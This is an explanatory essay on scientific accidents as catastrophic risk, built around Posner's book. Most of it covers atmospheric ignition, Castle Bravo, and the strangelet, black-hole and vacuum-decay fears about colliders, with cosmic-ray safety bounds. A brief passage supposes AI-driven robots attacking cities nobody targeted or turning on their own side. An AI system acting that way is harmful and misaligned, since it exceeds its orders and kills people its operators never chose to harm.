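# Scientific accidents as a catastrophic risk: robots, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, particle accelerators and engineered crops

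## What counts as a scientific accident

A scientific accident is an unintended disaster caused by research or a new technology. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used the term in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. His examples were particle accelerators, which smash atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light; microscopic machines that copy themselves; genetically modified crops and animals; and robots with artificial intelligence, including robots that could win wars. No accident with any of these has come near the scale Posner had in mind. The subject therefore consists largely of arguments about events that have not happened, and the conclusions depend heavily on what one accepts as evidence.

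Posner approached the subject as an economist of law. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*, he compared the expected cost of each danger with the cost of guarding against it, and proposed a permanent body of experts to inform the public debate. The book had a mixed reception. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review for economists, found its plea for more study persuasive but its analytical framework thin and unevenly applied.

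### Posner's four classes

The book's table of contents, as reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, lists natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes and intentional catastrophes. Asteroid impacts are natural, climate change is man-made and unintended, and bioterrorism is intentional. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005), a law-review note with page references to the book, groups accelerators, self-replicating nanomachines, modified plants and animals, and artificial intelligence under scientific accidents.

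Posner groups these risks together because "technology is the cause of these risks", as he writes in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a set of extracts published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He concludes that slowing technology down may be the right response. His grouping is therefore partly about remedies, since slowing technology down would not stop an asteroid. As a definition it is too loose, because power stations and the gene splicing that a bioterrorist would use are also technology.

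Parson notes that Posner ends up with one main risk in each class, and that for scientific accidents he keeps the particle accelerator, a kind of machine already running in 2004. Posner sets aside omnivorous nanomachines and superintelligent machines because they would need decades of further progress. Stone reports that Posner favours continuing with modified crops, which were already being farmed, because the benefits are large and the dangers unlikely to materialise. The classes sort risks by cause, but Posner allows that dangers from different classes could combine.

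### Drawing the borders

Under this definition, the harm must be unintended, but the act that causes it can be deliberate. Physicists intend to switch on the accelerator, farmers to sow the crop, and a general to send the robots, but none of them intends the disaster. The definition also does not require carelessness, since a team may have checked everything that anyone at the time knew how to check.

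Accidents contrast most clearly with misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. A terrorist who releases an altered smallpox virus and a technician who drops a flask of it may start the same epidemic. The two cases call for different precautions, because background checks and police work can help stop a terrorist but do little to prevent a dropped flask.

Climate change is harder to exclude, since technology causes it and nobody wants it. But its damage builds up from billions of ordinary acts, each almost harmless, whereas a scientific accident has a trigger, such as an experiment, a release or a program that somebody starts. Slow accumulation also gives warning, and scientists measured the warming for decades. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Parson explains that Posner's worry about the climate was abrupt change, and a modified plant might spread for years before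 anyone noticed.

Harm can also arise from competition. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that careful calculation had put the chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The Americans would have preferred to wait, but they might have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler might not wait. If everyone had then died, nobody would have wanted that outcome. Bostrom still declines to treat this as a clean case of accident, because the bomb's makers knew the risk and would have held off had all sides been able to agree. He reserves the word "inadvertent" for bad luck, where the parties would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

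That rule is stricter than ordinary usage, and a wider one suits Posner's examples better. Under the wider rule, an accident happens when an experiment or machine does something destructive that its makers did not want, regardless of why they hurried. Harm is not an accident if every device works as designed and people suffer only because no rival could risk stopping. An arms race that ends in a first strike, for example, involves no technical mistake.

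An epidemic that research sets off unintentionally is a scientific accident, although laboratory escapes are not among Posner's main examples. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus spread through China and the Soviet Union and then much of the world. It closely matched strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they pass from person to person, so 25 years of natural spread should have made this one quite different, and many virologists concluded that it had been frozen in the meantime. Whether it leaked from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial remains unsettled, but the epidemic counts as a scientific accident either way. It was fairly mild, and many older people resisted the virus because they had been exposed to related strains in their youth.

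Weapons deployed on purpose raise a different difficulty, because they are meant to cause harm. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Stone reports that Posner thought robots several generations on might be able to beat any nation in a war, and in the extracts from MIRI, Posner warns that robots without careful programming might prove "indiscriminately destructive". If such robots win a war that their owners started, the enemy deaths are intended. If the robots then attack cities that nobody told them to attack, or turn on their own side, those further deaths are an accident. One deployment can cause both kinds of harm, so it makes more sense to classify each harm separately than to classify the whole event. Civilian deaths are still hard to classify when a commander uses a weapon knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.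 The commander does not aim at the civilians, but calling their deaths an accident would excuse too much.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, an account of a talk Posner gave in Washington, describes catastrophes as ranging from tens of millions of deaths to the end of the human race. Bostrom uses the term "civilizational devastation" for an event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is more than 1.2 billion people.

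Extinction means the death of all humans. Even an event that killed 99% of people would leave about eighty million survivors, far more than were alive when farming began. Showing that a technology could kill a billion people therefore does not show that it could kill everyone. The last survivors are much harder to kill than the first victims because they live in remote places or have some natural resistance.

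Stone objects to Posner's rigid line between catastrophic and sub-catastrophic events, and asks why one that killed a quarter of humanity should be left out of the discussion. This seems right as a complaint about priorities, but the line still matters for what we can learn in advance. An escaped virus may infect a laboratory, a town or a continent, so we can learn something about large escapes from small ones. Some people feared that accelerators could convert the whole Earth into another form of matter, and that accident has no smaller version to learn from.

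### The accident argument

The fear behind Posner's examples has a common shape, which one can write out as five premises.

1. The technology can start a destructive process that nobody intends.
2. The process sustains itself: once started, it spreads or grows without further human action.
3. Nothing stops it short of killing everyone.
4. It can happen before trial and error teaches people how to prevent it.
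5. Those in charge may fail to foresee it or to halt it.

If all five premises hold, the technology could end humanity unintentionally, but the argument doesn't show how likely that is. To estimate the probability, one has to multiply the chance of the first premise by the chance of the second given the first, and so on through the fifth. If each of these chances were one in ten, the result would be one in 100,000. The chances have to be conditional because the premises are seldom independent, and for most technologies nobody knows what the chances are. Since the argument depends on all five premises, a critic needs to refute only one.

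The first premise is easy to accept, because almost any powerful technology can start something that nobody wanted. The second is harder to accept, but self-sustaining processes do exist, and fires and epidemics are familiar examples. Parson mentions a stranger case that Posner used as an analogy. In 1998, stocks of the AIDS drug ritonavir began to turn spontaneously into a different crystal form, which did not work as a medicine. Prion diseases such as mad cow disease spread in a comparable way, as misfolded proteins cause others to misfold.

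The third premise is the hardest to defend because most such processes stop. Fires, for example, run out of fuel. According to Stone, Posner himself argued that humans have come through every pandemic so far and that natural selection favours germs of limited lethality, because a germ that kills its host too quickly has less chance to spread. Anyone defending the third premise for a new technology has to explain why it would escape such limits. An engineered organism or machine might escape them, since natural selection has not shaped it. That possibility is worth examining but is not yet a reason to accept the premise.

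Most technologies have become safer through trial and error, as engineers learned from bridges that fell and boilers that burst. The fourth premise rules out that kind of learning, either because the first failure is fatal or because the process moves too fast for people to respond. The fifth premise concerns people and institutions. Posner thought that the public tends to overestimate the benefits of science and underestimate its drawbacks, and that people stop listening after a run of false prophecies.

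Evidence on these premises comes in several forms. Theory can rule a process out, but only if it holds under conditions nobody has yet created. Natural analogues are similar events that have occurred in nature without disaster, and they are better evidence the more closely they resemble the feared event. A safe track record is stronger evidence against large risks than small ones. A hundred safe trials make a risk of one in ten per trial very hard to believe, but they are almost no evidence against a risk of one in a million. Near misses show that safeguards fail, though it is often unclear how close they came to disaster. Experiments can test a premise when a small-scale version of the process exists. Expert estimates cover what remains, usually with less evidence behind them than readers would assume from a numerical figure.

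### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists had to deal with the accident argument while they were building the atomic bomb, which gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, or join together. This fusion would release energy and heat the neighbouring air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, add that the scientists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

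Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated the chance of ignition as very low. He "didn't believe it from the first minute", he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, was worried enough to take a train across the country to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton later spoke of "the ultimate catastrophe" in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He recalled that the two men concluded the question needed further experiments. When the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test, nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could rule out ignition on the evidence available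 at the time.

The best-known calculation is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated 14 August 1946, a year after Trinity. The nuclear-history blog Restricted Data cautions that the report may not reproduce the exact reasoning used during the war, though the logic was probably similar.

The report compares two rates. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. For the gains, the three physicists made assumptions that favoured disaster. They supposed that sufficiently energetic nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and they credited every fusion with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy for single particles), about the most that the main reaction could supply. The losses come from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, the electrons give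 off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The ratio of the two rates is what the report calls the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Ignition requires a value below 1. The physicists found a value above 1 at every temperature, so the fire would always lose energy faster than fusion could produce it. The margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. The particles that carry the energy of fusion travel some 57 metres through air, so a ball of about that radius would have to reach the dangerous temperature all at once. Heating it would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. In a larger fireball, the X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way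 out and carry off still more energy, so a larger fire is no easier to sustain.

In the calculation, the three physicists accept the first premise of the accident argument for the sake of argument and reject the second, though less confidently than the calculation's reputation suggests. Restricted Data points out that, in their closing paragraphs, they leave open the "distant possibility" of some less simple mode of burning and ask for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warn that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere with worldwide effects. The safety factor does not cover this outcome, which would have been a catastrophe short of extinction.

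The missing evidence began to arrive in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, with no sign of ignition. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what ignition would require. They found that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet one. They concluded that neither Earth's air nor its oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances.

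The wartime physicists were right by an enormous margin, but it is less clear that they were entitled to be so sure in July 1945. Three months after Trinity, Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Restricted Data suggests that Teller may have been overstating the old doubt to make the planned hydrogen bomb look safe by comparison. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who worried about the underwater tests planned for 1946, said the case for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe appeared "exceedingly weak". He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he feared a public backlash against science more than the end of the world.

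### Castle Bravo

Nuclear weapons scientists made a serious error in designing Castle Bravo, an early thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. They calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that of the two important lithium isotopes in the fuel, only lithium-6 would take part in the reaction. Fast neutrons also break lithium-7 apart, producing tritium, a potent fusion fuel. By Bostrom's account, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

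This was a scientific accident by the definition above, because the United States meant to explode the bomb but did not mean to poison anyone. It came nowhere near causing extinction, since the explosion ended when the fuel ran out, so the second premise fails. The accident matters for the fifth premise. The true yield was almost double the top of the stated range, and more careful arithmetic inside the same model would not have helped. The range accounted for uncertainty within the model but not for the chance that the model was wrong.

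This lesson applies only partly to the ignition calculation. The bomb's designers were trying to predict a yield accurately, so they could err in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to set a limit, and they chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. A limit set this way holds despite many errors in its inputs, but not if it omits a reaction that nobody thought to include, as happened with lithium-7 in 1954 and would have happened with the "less simple mode of burning" in 1946.

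### Discoveries with a hidden danger

Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". If a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, and this had been as easy to overlook as the behaviour of lithium-7, human history would have ended in 1945.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial discoveries, or some shade of grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom calls one kind of black ball a Type-0 vulnerability, meaning a discovery with a hidden danger that appears only when somebody tries it. The fourth premise of the accident argument is true of this kind by definition, because its first use causes the disaster.

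Bostrom's clearest example is an accelerator experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into a different kind and destroys the planet. He says that analysis gives this a negligible chance. If it happened anyway, he argues, a hidden flaw in the analysis, as at Castle Bravo, would be a likelier explanation than extraordinarily bad luck on a correct estimate. This is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities that rest on a single line of reasoning. It does not show that any particular experiment is dangerous, because the same argument applies to every safety calculation, including the many that were right.

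Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball of any type, and thinks only that nobody has grounds to be confident that it does not. His threshold is devastation, not extinction, so a technology could qualify as a black ball and still leave most of humanity alive. He accepts that the risk of accidental devastation from an invention is usually negligible. The risk deserves attention chiefly when a technology disturbs nature in some new way or creates unprecedented conditions. Teller's worry in 1942, for example, began with the observation that a nuclear explosion would produce a temperature never before reached on Earth.

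## Particle accelerators: the three feared processes

A collider uses electric fields to accelerate two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light, and magnets to steer them into each other. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, did this with heavy nuclei, mainly gold. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes how half of the nuclei ran clockwise around a ring 3,900 metres long and half ran the other way. A gold nucleus contains 197 protons and neutrons, which are made of smaller particles called quarks. For an instant the collisions reached temperatures above two trillion kelvin, at which protons and neutrons dissolve into a plasma of free quarks. Physicists built RHIC to study this plasma, the state the universe was in during its first microsecond.

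Some people feared that such a collision might create a strangelet, a lump of matter that converts whatever it touches. Others feared a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a change in the state of empty space. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined all three fears for Brookhaven in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000). They point out that a gold-gold collision at RHIC carried about 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), only six millionths of a joule and far less than a batter puts into a baseball. Energy has to be concentrated in a tiny volume to do anything new, and other colliders had already collided individual particles at higher energies than RHIC would. The new feature of heavy-ion machines was that hundreds of quarks collided at once.

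### From Lee-Wick matter to the 1999 alarm

The worry about heavy nuclei began in the 1970s. In 1971 the physicist Arnold Bodmer suggested that nuclei might collapse into a much denser form. In 1974 Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick proposed that protons and neutrons might lose most of their mass at high density, and that the resulting matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. The Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, was just starting to smash nuclei together to compress them. At a conference at Bear Mountain that year, somebody asked whether Lee-Wick matter, if it existed, could grow.

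Nobody followed up on the question until January 1978, when a committee that included Lee met in Berkeley for a day and a half. Kapusta reprints its one-page paper, dated May 1979. The committee reasoned that matter could grow this way only if it was both more stable than any known nuclear matter and electrically neutral, because a positive charge would repel other nuclei. It thought this combination very unlikely and added that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without harm. By then the Bevalac had been colliding light nuclei for several years, though it was not upgraded to handle uranium until later. When Kapusta asked the laboratory for a copy of the paper, the director's office found no record of it. Two physicists mentioned the closed meetings in a 1993 magazine article, and the FBI then put them on a watch list of possible targets for the Unabomber, who was mailing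 bombs to scientists.

The public became alarmed in 1999, as RHIC was about to start. After *Scientific American* described the project, a reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to ask whether it might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that strangelets might appear, and said they would do no harm. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the controversy, notes the irony that his letter, meant to calm fears about black holes, seems to have started a fear of strangelets. In July *The Sunday Times* of London asked whether RHIC would be "the final experiment". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss to review the dangers.

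### How a strangelet would grow

Protons and neutrons contain only up and down quarks. The strange quark is heavier and normally decays into these lighter kinds, but pressure can reverse the process. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so in compressed matter the up and down quarks have to fill states of higher and higher energy. Eventually the total energy is lower if some of them turn into strange quarks, despite the extra mass. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might have less energy than ordinary nuclei even without pressure. Ordinary nuclei would still survive, because changing one or two of their quarks raises the energy, and many would have to change at once to lower it.

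Jaffe and colleagues set out how a strangelet could destroy the Earth:

1. A collision produces a small strangelet with a negative charge.
2. The strangelet lasts at least a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material.
3. A nucleus, which is positive, attracts the strangelet. The strangelet absorbs some of its protons and neutrons and releases energy.
4. The larger strangelet is now positive, so it captures electrons until it is negative again and can attract another nucleus.
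5. The cycle repeats faster as the strangelet grows, because more quarks are available to capture electrons.

Stone quotes Posner's description of the end state, an inert, hyperdense sphere about 100 metres across, which Posner took from the astronomer Martin Rees. The figure is rough. At the density of an ordinary atomic nucleus, the Earth would be a ball nearly 400 metres across, so Rees's sphere would have to be more than fifty times denser than that.

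The growth might stop early if the strangelet reached a stable form with a positive charge, had no stable form at the next size up, or broke apart from the heat of its own reactions. Jaffe and colleagues could not calculate these possibilities, so they do not rely on them, and they know of "no absolute barrier" to the growth of a dangerous strangelet once it exists. Because that growth might well sustain itself, the case for safety depends on showing that no collision would produce such a strangelet.

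### Why physicists expect no dangerous strangelet

A collision could create a dangerous strangelet only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, its preferred charge is negative, and a collision can make it. Jaffe and colleagues consider all four conditions unlikely, and know of no plausible reason to expect that the charge would be negative or that a collision would produce strange matter.

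The expected charge of strange matter follows from the masses of its quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three add up to zero. Because strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. A positive strangelet repels nuclei and attracts electrons, forming something like an atom. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that a strangelet with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10^−200,000 per second.

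The force between quarks in strange matter is repulsive on average, and it is weaker for strange quarks, which favours having more of them. If the force were strong enough, the charge would turn negative, which would make a strangelet dangerous. But stronger repulsion would also make the strangelet less likely to be stable, because it pushes the matter apart.

Small lumps are less stable than large ones because more of their quarks lie at the surface. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that strangelets lighter than 10 to 30 protons could be stable. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2025) puts the likely threshold higher, at around 100. A higher threshold would make accelerators less likely to produce a stable strangelet, because collisions make large lumps far less often than small ones.

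Strangelets are difficult to produce partly because they are cold and dense, while the debris of a collision is at least ten times too hot. Jaffe and colleagues repeat a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1 would also need 22 strange quarks in one place. Measurements at lower energies showed how readily protons and neutrons clump together after a collision. Each additional proton or neutron in a clump cuts the yield about fiftyfold, and each strange quark cuts it by a further factor of about five. At these rates, such a strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions, whereas RHIC would produce 2 × 10^11 collisions over its planned ten years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the clumps that anyone had measured, but it also assumes that every suitable clump would turn into quark matter, which greatly favours production.

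Most models also predict fewer strangelets at higher energies, so RHIC should have been less likely to make them than older machines. The exception is a model called strangeness distillation, in which the hot plasma cools by evaporating from its surface, and the escaping particles carry off strange antiquarks and leave strange quarks behind. Jaffe and colleagues argue that the plasma seems to expand rapidly instead of evaporating slowly, and that RHIC's plasma would contain too little of the original nuclear matter for the process to work.

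Physicists had already looked for strangelets in two accelerators, Brookhaven's Alternating Gradient Synchrotron and CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron near Geneva. They fired gold, lead and sulphur nuclei at heavy targets and found no strangelets. Their detectors could register strangelets of either charge that lasted more than 50 billionths of a second. The Brookhaven result implied that collisions produced fewer than about one strangelet per billion. On its own, this is weak evidence of safety, because RHIC's planned total of collisions could still have produced 200 strangelets at that rate. Jaffe and colleagues in effect concede this by declining to use the searches as proof of safety. The searches do help to test models of strangelet production.

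Physicists do not yet know whether strange matter could be stable. Witten's conjecture is still unproven, according to *Strange Matter* (2025). *Abnormal dense and dilute nuclear systems* (2025) reports that strange matter is stable in some models, metastable (long-lasting but not permanent) in others, and unstable in the rest. *Constraints on QCD-based equation of state of quark stars* (2025) notes that quark matter made only of up and down quarks may have lower energy than strange matter under certain conditions. Equal numbers of up and down quarks would give such matter a positive charge, like that of a nucleus.

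The compact object HESS J1731-347 is one of the candidates for a star made of strange matter, but *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025) reports no definitive evidence of strangelets anywhere. If strange matter is stable, a trace of strangelets could convert every neutron star into a strange star, according to *The properties of strange quark matter and evolution of strange quark stars* (2026). Discovering a strange star would not mean that Earth is in danger. Even a positively charged strangelet could absorb neutrons, because they have no charge, but the nuclei in ordinary matter would repel it.

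The physicist Adrian Kent has sharply criticized how the RHIC physicists handled risk, but he reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against stability, negative charge and production convincing. The newer work leaves bulk stability more open, but the arguments about charge and production do not depend on bulk stability.

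### Black holes

A black hole forms when a mass lies entirely within its Schwarzschild radius, the distance inside which gravity is too strong for light to escape:

r = 2GM/c²

Here G is the strength of gravity, M is the mass and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, this radius is about 9 millimetres. Kapusta gives a radius of 10^−34 femtometre for the whole energy of a gold-gold collision at RHIC. A femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre, and a gold nucleus has a radius of about 7 femtometres. The collision would therefore have to squeeze its energy into a region some 7 × 10^34 times narrower than the nucleus.

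Jaffe and colleagues make a similar comparison by dividing the Schwarzschild radius by the size of the collision, so that a result of 1 would mean a black hole. They print 10^−22, but the mass and size they list give about 10^−33. This error makes gravity look stronger than it is, so it does not affect their conclusion.

The calculation assumes that gravity works the same way at tiny distances as at large ones. In the late 1990s theorists proposed that space might have extra dimensions, too small to notice, into which only gravity spreads. This would make gravity seem weak to us, but at distances smaller than the extra dimensions it would be much stronger, and the Schwarzschild radius for a given energy would be much larger. In some versions of the theory, CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could make microscopic black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) concludes that advances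 in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's dismissal of black holes in 1999. Nobody has found such dimensions, but the episode resembles the Castle Bravo error because a very small figure depended on a model that might have been incomplete.

If the LHC did make a black hole, physicists would expect it to evaporate. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off particles and lose mass, and that smaller ones do so faster. One from the LHC would weigh about as much as a small protein molecule and should disappear almost at once, before it could absorb anything. Quantum theory gives a separate reason to expect this, since a hole that forms from ordinary particles should be able to decay back into them.

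Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from an actual black hole, so CERN's physicists also considered black holes that do not evaporate. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found that every known theoretical framework rules out stable black holes. It also argued that, even if they could exist, they would either have already destroyed astronomical bodies or would grow too slowly to matter during the life of the solar system.

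### Vacuum decay

To physicists, empty space is a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. A metastable state can last a very long time even though another state has less energy. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance starts a crystal, which then spreads. If our vacuum is metastable, a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum could spread in a similar way. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, gives the energy of a simple bubble at rest:

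E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV

R is the bubble's radius, σ is the energy per unit area of its wall, and ΔV is the energy released per unit volume. Small bubbles collapse because the energy of the wall dominates. Above a radius of 2σ/ΔV, growth releases more energy than the added wall requires, and the bubble expands at close to the speed of light. Matter as we know it would not survive inside. Stone notes that this is the only one of the three accidents that would reach beyond the Earth.

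The Soviet physicist Lev Okun worked on this process with two colleagues in 1974. He recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that "my back shivered" when he first thought that a collider might start a bubble. He reassured himself that all possible collisions had already happened in the early universe, but one sceptic objected that nobody had collided two nuclei of lead. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Piet Hut and Martin Rees first discussed the danger in print in 1983. They rejected it because cosmic rays, the high-energy particles that cross space, have collided far more often than particles in any accelerator.

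Metastability was a speculation in 2000, but it has become the favoured reading of the data as physicists have learned more about the Higgs field, which fills space and gives elementary particles their mass. Whether the vacuum is metastable depends on the masses of the Higgs boson and of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Zhang (2026), in *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins*, gives the latest top-quark mass as 172.60 ± 0.27 billion electronvolts (GeV). With the central values, the field would have a lower-energy state beyond a barrier at around 10^10 GeV, more than a million times the energy of a proton in the LHC.

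With those values, our vacuum is metastable. It would be fully stable if the top quark were slightly lighter than measurements suggest, and *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) finds that the measurements do not rule this out. Both conclusions assume that today's theory of particles holds at energies far beyond any experiment. If the vacuum is metastable, *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) puts the rate of spontaneous decay at 10^−871 per billion years in a cube of space about three billion light years on a side. For the whole observable universe over its full age, the chance is still only around 10^−866.

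Strumia calculated that starting the decay on purpose would take a bubble of at least roughly 1,000 Higgs bosons, overlapping in a region billions of times narrower than a proton and carrying about 500 joules in total. Two colliding particles, however energetic, would have to turn into all of these bosons in just the right arrangement, which Strumia finds about as unlikely as decay with no trigger. A collision of two particles therefore cannot realistically make a bubble large enough to grow.

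This obstacle may be avoidable. In Strumia's simulations, a bubble forms when about 1,000 Higgs bosons converge on a point, or when several intense beams of electrons meet continuously. The electrons would need about seven million times the energy of the LHC's protons, and Strumia calls the idea unrealistic.

### Posner's older civilizations

Posner dismissed vacuum decay for a different reason. According to Stone, he argued that there are so many planets that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere. Some older civilization would then have built an accelerator as powerful as RHIC, and if such machines could destroy the universe, they would already have done so.

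This argument is weak. Nobody has found another civilization, and Posner suggests elsewhere in the book that advanced ones may destroy themselves by misusing technology, which would leave fewer to build accelerators. The argument also covers only civilizations close enough and early enough for a bubble they started to have reached us by now. If a civilization a billion light years away had started one 500 million years ago, it would not have reached us yet, and we would have no warning because no signal could outrun it.

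It also relies too heavily on our survival as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find themselves in places that have not been destroyed. Even if bubbles wiped out most regions of space, people in the remaining ones would see no damage. We need other evidence, such as the age of our planet compared with others, to tell whether we are typical or lucky.

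Posner's argument is unnecessary for machines like RHIC, because cosmic rays provide a natural comparison that requires no assumptions about alien physicists. That comparison does not extend to the beams Strumia imagines. He estimates that 1,000 cosmic rays have never collided at one point with energies anywhere near the required level. If anyone could ever build such a machine, the case for its safety would depend almost entirely on theory.

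## Particle accelerators: what cosmic rays and safe operation show

Cosmic rays are mostly protons, with some heavier nuclei. They strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars constantly, and a few carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply. The cosmic-ray argument infers that collisions in accelerators are safe because nature has made similar ones for billions of years without disaster. It has three premises:

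1. Nature makes collisions equivalent to those in the accelerator.
2. Nature has made far more of them than the accelerator will.
3. The objects that cosmic rays hit have survived, and we would know if they had not.

The argument is attractive because it could hold even if physicists were wrong about strangelets, black holes or the vacuum. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, because natural collisions differ from those in a collider in ways that could matter.

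### From a count to an upper bound

Proton collisions at the LHC are the easiest case. CERN designed the machine for collisions of 14 TeV, with two beams meeting head-on. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, and it needs much more energy to match the collider. For one proton hitting another at rest, the requirement is roughly

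cosmic-ray energy = (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × rest energy of a proton)

A proton's rest energy is about 0.00094 TeV, so a cosmic ray must have about 100,000 TeV to match a collision energy of 14 TeV. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays a thousand times more energetic than that.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* reports that each square centimetre of the Earth receives about 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays of at least this energy per second. That makes more than 3 × 10^22 collisions over the planet's surface in 4.5 billion years. CERN expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of a billion.

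We can estimate the risk from this count if we assume that every collision has the same unknown chance p of destroying its target. N natural collisions would then cause Np disasters on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−Np). If Np were 10, the Earth would have had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving, so p is unlikely to be much larger than 1/N. An accelerator that makes n collisions then has a total risk of at most about n/N. For the LHC, the Earth's survival gives a limit of 2 × 10^17 ÷ 3 × 10^22, or about 1 in 150,000. The Sun's survival lowers this limit to about 1 in 1.5 billion.

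These figures are proposed upper bounds on the probability, and they are slightly optimistic. Kent points out that if Np is exactly 1, the target still has a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not clear evidence against a risk of that size. For 95% confidence, the bound has to be three times larger.

Vacuum decay allows the largest count, because a bubble that started anywhere within a vast region of space would have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues, updating the work of Hut and Rees, estimated that 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies had taken place in that region. Dividing RHIC's planned 2 × 10^11 collisions by 10^47 gives a bound of 2 × 10^−36. For gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays, they put the bound at 2 × 10^−26. They had to extrapolate from measurements at lower energies, because nobody had measured such heavy nuclei in cosmic rays at RHIC's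 energies, but an error of many orders of magnitude would hardly matter.

### Strangelets on the Moon

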